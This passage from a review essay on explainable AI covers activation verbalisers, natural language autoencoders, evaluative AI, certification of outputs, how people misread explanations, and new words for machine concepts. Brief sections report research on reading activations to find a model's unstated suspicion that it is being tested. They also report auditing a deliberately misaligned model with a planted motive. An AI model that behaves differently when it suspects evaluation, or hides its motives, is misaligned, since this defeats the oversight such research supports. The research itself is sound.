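LatentQA, which scored 0.48 in the same comparison, trains the verbaliser on examples that each contain activations, a question and an answer. For instance, the activations might come from a prompt that asks for a reply with a touch of "triumphant hubris". The question is how the assistant writes its replies, and the answer is that they convey self-assured victory. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

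In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added more varied training tasks, such as classifying texts and predicting the surrounding words from activations. They tested the resulting oracle on a model trained to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. When they gave the oracle the model's activations, its answers revealed the aim of the game and the secret word.

These methods need training questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, do without them. A verbaliser turns activations h into a short text, and a second language model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is

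1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early versions produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which later training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

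Researchers have used the descriptions to make discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

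### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser is itself a language model that learned many facts in training. Suppose the target model has just processed "United States" and a researcher asks the verbaliser which currency the activations represent. The answer "dollar" could mean that the target retrieved that fact, or that the verbaliser only identified the country from the activations and supplied the currency itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) designed several controls to distinguish these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

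An ordinary copy of the model first answered the questions using only the original text, without any activations. On six kinds of factual question, it averaged 0.64 accuracy with Llama 3, the same as a verbaliser trained on LatentQA. With Ministral, the ordinary copy scored 0.68 and the verbaliser 0.61. These tests therefore couldn't show that the verbaliser had learned anything about the target model beyond the text the target was given.

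For the second control, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched the LatentQA verbaliser on most of the six kinds of question. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the input text and answering from it, as any other reader of the text would.

The third control used facts that only the target knew. Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies, but not the verbaliser. Accuracy depended on how easily the verbaliser could guess the facts:

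| Invented biographies | Accuracy on country of origin |
|---|---|
| Country fits the person's name | 0.72 |
| Countries shuffled among the people | 0.03 |
| Invented names and countries | 0.00 |

The zero might mean only that the facts were hard to find in the activations. In a related test, even a probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute. The reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target, is more convincing. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but its accuracy was between 12% and 45%. Its correct answers must have come from its own training, because the target had never encountered the invented facts.

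Later work has tried to reduce this problem. Bauer and colleagues split a model's chain of thought in two and train on questions about the second part, using activations from the first. They choose questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Zhao and colleagues' system reconstructs the text from the activations, and another model answers questions using only the reconstruction. This approach scored 0.61 on the test where LatentQA scored 0.48, and users can see which step failed. But it mainly recovers the input, which an operator usually already has.

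### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders often get the theme right and the details wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, for Claude Opus 4.6, the input text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% about named entities and 24% about other details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each one, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

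A description containing an invented name can still convey that the passage is about someone's real name. When Lek and colleagues gave another language model only the descriptions, it identified properties such as topic and tense with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions were therefore useful overall, even though most of their individual claims were unsupported.

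Better reconstruction doesn't ensure truer descriptions. Zhang and Turner began training one autoencoder on normal summaries by Claude and another on deliberately false ones. After training, they reconstructed activations almost equally well, with scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the claims made by the one started on false summaries were implausible given the text. One likely reason for the similar scores is that both correctly quoted the last token of the passage, which matters far more for reconstruction than the rest of the description.

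Studies disagree about whether training makes false or unsupported claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In Zhang and Turner's normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims and poor writing increase in three models as reconstruction improved. They reduced the increase by rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, not just for producing one good reconstruction.

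Repetition helps identify reliable claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle for a secret word ten times. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of the ten agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this level of agreement occurred in only 19.4% of cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) also found that agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. But agreement can't rule out a shared error, since a verbaliser may draw on the same mistaken association every time.

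### Testing descriptions against behaviour

Researchers have no source text to check a description of a model's "thinking" against, so they test whether the description predicts behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description which suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

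They also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so, by reading descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned suspecting a test. More realistic prompts tended to reduce these signs. The method can miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model's own text revealed more suspicion than the descriptions did.

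The broadest test so far found no benefit. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a target model's behaviour, using real cases from CHIVE. Its predictions were no better with access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them, and an operator who asks why a model did something needs that connection. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

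The descriptions can still help with auditing. In another experiment, agents with a natural language autoencoder discovered why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly, without seeing its training data. But researchers had planted that motive, which may have been easier to detect than the causes of everyday behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise finds that a better reconstruction of activations doesn't necessarily reproduce behaviour more accurately. The paper suggests using activations alongside the chain of thought to find which internal representations carry the effect of a change.

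CHIVE's experiments can also train a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a given edit would have changed the result. Training on the measured outcomes improved predictions for new cases, for prompts from another source and for planted hints. Training models to write full explanations gave mixed results. Answering yes or no about a cause someone else has proposed is easier than naming the cause, which is what an operator usually wants the model to do.

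For now, a model's account of itself is most useful when it contains a claim that someone can test. If an assistant says it would have refused a loan without the applicant's second income, the bank can remove that income and run the case again. The bank can also rephrase the question to see whether the account changes. If the assistant says nothing else influenced it, the bank has no single case to rerun. Barez and colleagues warn that self-reports alone can't establish that a hidden influence is absent.

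## Two views that start from the user: fit the explanation to the person, or verify the output instead

All the views so far start from the model, but the psychologists Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein and the computer scientist Tim Miller start from the operator. They look at how people explain things to each other and how experts make decisions, and use this to work out what an AI system should show. Other critics agree that most current explanations don't suit operators, but conclude that operators need evidence that the output is reliable more than they need a better explanation.

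### What people expect from an explanation

In earlier work, Miller drew on the social sciences to describe good explanations as contrastive, selective and conversational, as Ahn, Lin and colleagues recount in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025). A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. An analyst who asks why the detector flagged a payment may mean "why this one and not yesterday's?" or "why fraud and not a mistyped amount?", and the two questions need different answers. Facts that the two payments share can't answer the first question, even if they contributed heavily to the score.

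People also expect an explainer to select one or two causes from the many that played a part, and to answer follow-up questions. All three habits reduce the number of chunks a person has to hold in mind at once. The comparison removes what the two cases share, selection removes minor causes, and conversation spreads the rest over several turns.

Ahn and colleagues give two explanations for a refused loan. The complete one covers the applicant's credit history, credit score, existing credit, bank balance, employment, income, marital status and rent. The contrastive one includes only that the applicant has no job or income, whereas an approved customer had a job and earned $32,500 more.

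### Evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses

A contrastive explanation still justifies the system's answer. A clinician can learn why the system chose bronchitis over pneumonia, but not what evidence supports pneumonia. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to decide and then justifies it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, though his description makes Bluster unappealing.

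The better argument for Prudence comes from research on experts. Klein and colleagues studied expert decision-makers and developed the Data/Frame theory. A frame is a person's working account of a situation, such as a suspected diagnosis. The person uses it to decide which data to look for, and revises or drops it if the data don't fit. Experts typically narrow the options to a few by intuition, then examine them one at a time. Good experts look for evidence against each option as well as for it.

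A recommendation interrupts a clinician who is trying to explain a patient's symptoms, because the clinician now has to explain the system's output too. Miller argues that people then tend to fixate on the recommended answer or ignore the system. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option the user is considering and doesn't necessarily recommend any of them.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system on the weight of evidence, a measure usually defined as

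log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ],

where e is a piece of evidence and h a hypothesis. Suppose that 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 20% of other skin lesions. An irregular border then has a weight of log 3, or about +1.10, in favour of melanoma. If 10% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions have an even colour, an even colour has a weight of about −1.39. Provided the two features are independent within each group, the weights add up to −0.29, which lowers the odds of melanoma by a quarter. Each chunk is a named observation that counts for or against something the doctor already has in mind. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that displays positive and negative evidence of this kind for different skin cancer diagnoses.

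In experiments with people, Le and colleagues found that their system led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either a recommendation or an explanation alone. However, it slightly increased under-reliance compared with recommendations, so some people became more independent but also rejected good advice.

The approach also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. A difficult diagnosis fits that description much better than a queue of several hundred fraud alerts.

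A harder problem arises when the clinician never thinks of the right disease. Miller allows the system to help narrow down the options, but if it ranks them by likelihood, it is effectively recommending the first one. The weights also come from a model, so the evidence can be as unfaithful as any other explanation.

### Seven kinds of explanation

Hoffman and colleagues examined how much existing systems helped people trying to understand them. According to a summary by Afroogh and colleagues, the study started from 165 articles and kept 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 that produced actual explanations. Hoffman and colleagues sorted the explanations into seven kinds, which the table illustrates using the imaginary fraud detector.

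| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features | The amount and the distance from home mattered most |
| Successes | Similar frauds that the detector caught |
| Failures | Honest payments that it flagged |
| The AI's reasoning | The steps from the inputs to the score |
| Diagnosis of failures | It scores people too high when they have just moved house |
| Exploration | The analyst changes the amount and sees the new score |
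| Interactive adaptation | The analyst and the system respond to each other, and the explanation changes as they do |

Interactive adaptation contributed most to people's understanding, but developers used it least. Most systems offered little support for reasoning or no interaction. Attributions and heatmaps fall mainly into the first row, but answering DARPA's question "When do you fail?" requires the third and fifth.

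The sample ends in 2021, before language models made it easy to add conversation to almost any system. Developers have since built many conversational explainers, so the gap that Hoffman and colleagues found has probably narrowed. But later experiments give reason to doubt that conversation leaves people with a correct understanding.

### Seeing, reading and interpreting

An explanation can also fail before anyone reasons about it. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide understanding into three stages in a model called CUE, short for Cognitive Understanding of Explanations. A person perceives the explanation, comprehends its content, and interprets what it implies about the AI model. Each stage depends on a different property:

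- Legibility supports perception. A heatmap in pale yellow on white fails here, because people can't pick out the important regions.
- Readability supports comprehension. People can see every branch of a decision tree with more than 20 nested levels, but they can't follow it.
- Interpretability supports interpretation. "Model output reflects input patterns" is easy to see and read, but nobody can infer a cause from it.

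The reader's goals and knowledge also matter. To use a heatmap, a reader has to know what red means and enough about the subject to judge whether a fin marked in red is a good reason to call something a fish.

Labarta and colleagues tested the model by showing heatmaps to 455 people, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Participants looked at 16 images with heatmaps in three colour schemes, judged whether the AI had classified each image correctly, and rated their confidence and effort. One scheme, Cividis, was designed with colour-blind readers in mind.

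Colour made no significant difference to accuracy. People with impairments reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency than the others under every scheme, and Cividis didn't help. The efficiency gap between the groups (0 means no difference) was 0.25 for a plain blue-white-red scheme, 0.52 for Cividis and 0.69 for the third scheme.

Labarta and colleagues take these results as support for CUE, but the results support only part of it. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, although their average confidence was 73%. If hardly anyone could interpret the heatmaps in any colour, the experiment couldn't show whether better legibility improves interpretation. It does show that accessible colours don't guarantee an accessible display, and that people can feel fairly sure of an explanation that isn't helping them.

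### Reading what isn't there

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted disease and were simple and transparent, so the explanations were faithful and any errors came from how participants read them. Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but gave no basis for judging the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

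| Type of explanation | Correct on what it stated |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two variables | 85% |
| Overall importance of each variable | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's structure | 50% |

For statements that the explanations neither confirmed nor ruled out, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three answers. People understood the maps and importance scores best, but these were also among the explanations from which they most often inferred too much. For example, an importance score can show that body mass index matters to a model without showing whether a higher value raises the predicted risk. People who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

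Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people to find out how such errors arise. The participants studied the case of an applicant whose request for a higher credit card limit had received a low score. One explanation gave Shapley contributions, another gave a counterfactual, and a third gave a set of curves, each showing how the score would change as one fact about the applicant varied. None of the three contained enough information to answer all the interviewer's questions, but participants rarely pointed this out. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine took a curve's size or shape as a measure of importance.

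The researchers call such explanations leaky, because interpreting them correctly requires details that the simplification hides. This complicates the human-centred view, since selecting what to include makes an explanation shorter but leaves gaps that readers fill with their own assumptions.

More information didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Interviewees who saw all three explanations together tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm it. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation often left the earlier misreading in place, because it never told people what they had got wrong.

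The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that adds this step. It works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on screen can supply it. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. Xuan and colleagues evaluated it with 316 people. After a practice period, participants answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation didn't contain the answers to six of the questions, and the table shows how often people recognised this.

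| Practice with | Shapley contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that says what the explanation can't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| The full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups practised for longer, and about three-quarters of their questions went beyond what the explanation could show, so they may partly have learned that "cannot tell" is often the right answer. Their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% for Shapley contributions with the full Navigator, so they weren't simply giving that answer every time. The improvement is substantial, but people still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions minutes after practising.

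### Does tailoring help?

Ahn and colleagues asked 698 people to rank six styles of explanation for a decision about a loan, a medical diagnosis, a late arrival or a film recommendation. Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for trust, usefulness, understandability, sufficiency and general preference. They found it harder to pick out what mattered in it, but felt that it helped them most to understand the decision. These rankings are evidence against the view that people prefer contrastive and selective explanations to a full list of causes.

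The ranking changed with the situation. For the refused loan, people preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with an approved customer. For the late arrival, a comparison with the user's normal journey did about as well as the complete explanation. In written comments, 14 people disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked being compared with someone similar.

Earlier studies also conflict. Ahn and colleagues cite one in which contrastive explanations improved decisions in emotion recognition and another in which they did not help people match their trust to the AI's reliability. Detailed explanations have increased understanding in some experiments and over-reliance in others.

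These results give more support to fitting an explanation to the decision than to the reader's personality. Personal traits were weak predictors. A rational decision-making style, for instance, predicted motivation to look into a decision with a coefficient of only 0.07, where 1 would be a very strong link. The study also measured which explanations people liked in imaginary cases where they received a decision. An operator who has to make a decision might prefer different ones, and the experiments on misreading show that people don't necessarily understand the explanations they like.

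### The case for checking outputs instead

Afroogh and colleagues (February 2026) draw a more radical conclusion from findings like these. They identify four symptoms and nine root causes, and argue that reforms such as adding interaction would leave the root causes in place.

Studies of users have found several problems with explanations. Explanations often increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. They help developers find bugs more than they help the end users for whom DARPA intended them. They can also backfire. When a chatbot explained a sexist answer by pointing to its training data, people took this as an excuse. Explanations work worst for people with little education or digital experience, who may need help most.

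Two of the nine root causes are paradoxes. One is the conflict between deep and simple explanations. The other extends their argument that a completely faithful stand-in would leave no black box to explain. If the stand-in isn't completely faithful, they argue, people need a third model to explain the mismatch, then a fourth, and so on. But people don't need a third model if they can measure the mismatch directly, as they can with LIME.

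Two more root causes are that readers mistake a statement about a model's arithmetic for one about beliefs and reasons, and mistake a pattern inside the model for a cause in the world.

The remaining five are assumptions that Afroogh and colleagues consider false: that people must understand a system to trust it, that AI reasons as people do, that knowledge forms mainly through computation on data, that AI can produce reliable knowledge without ongoing expert feedback, and that explanations make people's trust match a system's reliability. Rejecting the third and fourth is a weak argument against explainable AI, since someone can build a heatmap or a scorecard without believing either. The fifth matters most to operators, and experiments can test it.

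The proposed alternative resembles how medicine evaluates drugs. Doctors have used the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Clinical trials established its effects, and patients rely on doctors and pharmacists without studying pharmacology. Similarly, domain experts would test an AI system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. Afroogh and colleagues want standard tests for each field, expert review panels, records of accuracy across varied settings, and networks in which qualified people can challenge results. Research on how models work would continue, but operators wouldn't have to wait for it before using a system.

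They think this is especially needed when several AI agents work together and choose their own tools. A neat explanation of the final result could hide a data leak or a failure that spread from one agent to the next. Tamper-resistant logs and rules enforced while the agents run would give an operator something more reliable to check.

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, take a position in between. They accept unexplained tools, such as systems that analyse X-rays, as assistants to experts who know the tools' reliability and limits. They still demand explanations from autonomous systems in critical fields, and they think machine learning alone can't provide them. So they build agents that reason with explicit knowledge and use machine learning for tasks such as movement.

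### What certification leaves out

A certificate describes performance under the conditions the experts tested, but an operator often needs help with a case unlike most of the tested ones. Suppose a diagnostic model was right for 95% of 10,000 test patients, but only three of them had the same rare combination of illnesses as the patient in the clinic. Even if the model got all three right, that would be weak evidence that it is reliable for this patient, because a model that is right 37% of the time for such patients would get three out of three about once in 20 attempts.

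Conditions also change. Afroogh and colleagues mention sepsis models that detected patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such a model could pass every test at the hospital where it learned those patterns but fail at one with different routines. Testing at several hospitals might expose the fault, but so might an explanation that listed the time of a blood test among the main reasons for its prediction. Acetaminophen has the same composition everywhere, whereas developers keep retraining models. Doctors also know to be careful with the drug in some patients, such as those with severe liver disease.

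Certification could provide comparable warnings for AI. Thorough testing is probably a better way to answer DARPA's questions about when a system succeeds and fails than any list of input contributions, but it doesn't show why the system produced a particular output.

That gap matters most to people who want to contest a decision. If a bank refuses a loan and points to a certificate showing 95% accuracy, the applicant can't tell whether the refusal is among the 5% of decisions that are wrong. To contest it, they need to know, for example, that the bank used the wrong income or counted a debt they had already repaid. The sceptics' objection that an unfaithful explanation would send the applicant after the wrong error is a reason to require explanations that someone can check, such as a counterfactual the bank has run through the model.

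Verification also depends on how soon the correct answer is known. A doctor can check an outlined organ on a scan immediately, but a prediction of arrest within two years may take two years to check. If experts have to review every output in the meantime, the system saves them little work. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert review could create bottlenecks, introduce the biases of a discipline, and give powerful interests a way to control who certifies what. Accuracy also doesn't ensure that people use a system. Afroogh and colleagues cite one, Kuro, that was 90% accurate but engaged only 10% of its users.

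*Beyond Explainable AI* also has a narrower target than its title suggests, since it criticises only post-hoc explanations for end users. It does not extend that criticism to inherently interpretable models, and it supports research on model internals for developers. It also recommends tailoring communication to different groups of users, with experts as intermediaries, and lists Miller's evaluative AI among the approaches it favours. A hospital could therefore follow both views by having specialists test a system that shows evidence for and against each diagnosis. They would have to test the evidence as well as the final decisions, since a doctor may rely on a single misleading piece of evidence.

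## Whether a model's concepts have human counterparts

A hospital that shows doctors a system's evidence has to assume that they will recognise what the evidence describes. In 2022, Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that brought cognitive chunks into explainable AI, pictured the problem as two overlapping sets of concepts, those that people have (H) and those that a machine has (M). For the imaginary fraud detector, "foreign payment" might belong to both. A shop's reputation for honesty belongs only to H if nothing in the data records it. A pattern across twelve inputs that predicts fraud but that no analyst has noticed belongs only to M.

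A label in human words is accurate only where the model's concept overlaps with the human one. Suppose the twelve-input pattern appears mostly at night, and someone labels it "unusual hour". An analyst who sees that label on a payment made at noon will probably dismiss the alert, although the pattern is present and the payment may well be fraudulent.

### What each view assumes

Input attributions and counterfactuals assume the least about the inside of the model, because their units are inputs that people chose and named. But if a model combines twelve inputs into one pattern, an attribution lists the twelve separately without showing that they belong together. Models built on named concepts are meant to use only concepts that people also have, which works only if human concepts are sufficient for the task.

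The search for internal features depends most on a large overlap between the model's concepts and human ones. Language models label features with existing words, so a feature with no human counterpart gets the nearest familiar name. Activation verbalisers have the same limit. In evaluative AI, the hypotheses are familiar because the clinician supplies them, but the evidence may not be. One advantage of certifying a system by its outputs is that it doesn't require any shared concepts.

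### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need neologisms, or new words, for machine concepts. They assume, rather than show, that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their main example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised expert commentators, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. They also expect that concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on close inspection.

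Researchers may not look closely at whether a model's concept matches the human one, because they are biased towards finding familiar things. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages readers to assume that the neuron also handles sarcasm or faint praise as a person would. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it is a machine's concept and that how it differs from the human concept is still unknown.

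Inventing a word also means choosing a level of abstraction. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would almost never be useful. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. Words that stay in use, such as "doomscroll", leave out most of the detail but still convey something. Hewitt and colleagues consider a complete circuit-level account of a network too detailed. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the animal's behaviour from the map. By contrast, a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is true of the chess program but too vague to predict its next move.

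Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything in the words they already have, but say that the descriptions would be long and hard to combine. Someone without the word "house" would have to repeat its definition each time, and would struggle to come up with "houseboat". In the terms of memory research, a name lets people remember a paragraph of description as one chunk, but only after practice, as the struggles of Smith's ten-minute learners showed. A new word might therefore be worth learning for a fraud analyst who sees the same pattern in 20 alerts a day, but not for an applicant who reads a single refusal letter.

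### How to train a word

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to give a language model a new word. A language model stores each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses as input whenever the token appears. They add an embedding for the new word, put the word into ordinary prompts, and train only that embedding, so the model's behaviour can't change in prompts that leave the word out.

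Each training example consists of a prompt x containing the word, a chosen response y⁺ that fits the concept, and a rejected response y⁻ that doesn't. A later version of the method minimises

−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β r(y⁺)),

where r(y) is the logarithm of how many times more probable response y has become since training began, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The first term makes the word favour chosen responses over rejected ones. The second makes the chosen responses more likely in their own right.

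Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words for Google's Gemma model. One, for length, replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when the request used ordinary English, and met them much more often with the new word. Another word asked for varied answers. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten uniformly random guesses have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma varied its guesses much more and found the target far sooner.

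Those two words convey human concepts to a machine, while the third was meant to convey a machine's concept to humans. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, but refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was extremely not good. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference. People did learn that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores, but they could express this preference in ordinary English.

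### What the follow-up studies found

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. When asked what the words meant, Gemma described the one for wrong answers as signalling "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training examples contained no descriptions.

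To check such descriptions, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms. The more powerful Gemini model compiled the descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, so they were not purely Gemma's. Gemini might have used the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content.

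Gemma gave an odd synonym, "lack", for a new word that called for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no exposure to the new word, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but a person might also guess that "a lack answer" meant an answer with something missing.

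Existing words are often enough when the concept is familiar. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When asked to explain the new word for children's answers, Mistral also produced non-words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that it was failing to spell the new token rather than inventing vocabulary.

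Nearly all these concepts came from people, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that only machines have. In the closest case, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to request answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word therefore carried a concept from one model to another. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether a person could learn to recognise that concept.

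### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In an earlier study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did try to teach people concepts from a model. They looked in Google DeepMind's AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked and could learn, defining a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice, so its concepts don't come from human teachers.

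They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. Such positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in its training. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations z⁺ along the preferred continuation and z⁻ along rejected ones, then looked for a direction v such that

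v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Of the directions that met this condition, they sought one with few nonzero entries. The idea is that AlphaZero chose the preferred line because it contained more of some concept, and that v measures how much. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, some already familiar and others relevant to only one position. The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new examples. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

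The second filter tested novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. Passing the filter shows that a concept rarely arises in AlphaZero's representation of human play, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and seldom get to use it.

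Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles can be calculated.

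| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king and then retreat. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, a natural developing move. But the pawn move weakens the king, and a few moves later White can profitably give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea clever. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept, which involved valuing space above material, didn't transfer. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new one afterwards.

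All four grandmasters improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles out of 52, and the fourth solved only one more. The later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned that the right move is often one they would normally reject, which any dozen of AlphaZero's solutions could have taught them. Schut and colleagues used random positions to control for general learning when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but they describe no such control for the grandmasters. Counting only AlphaZero's exact move as correct could understate learning, since the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another.

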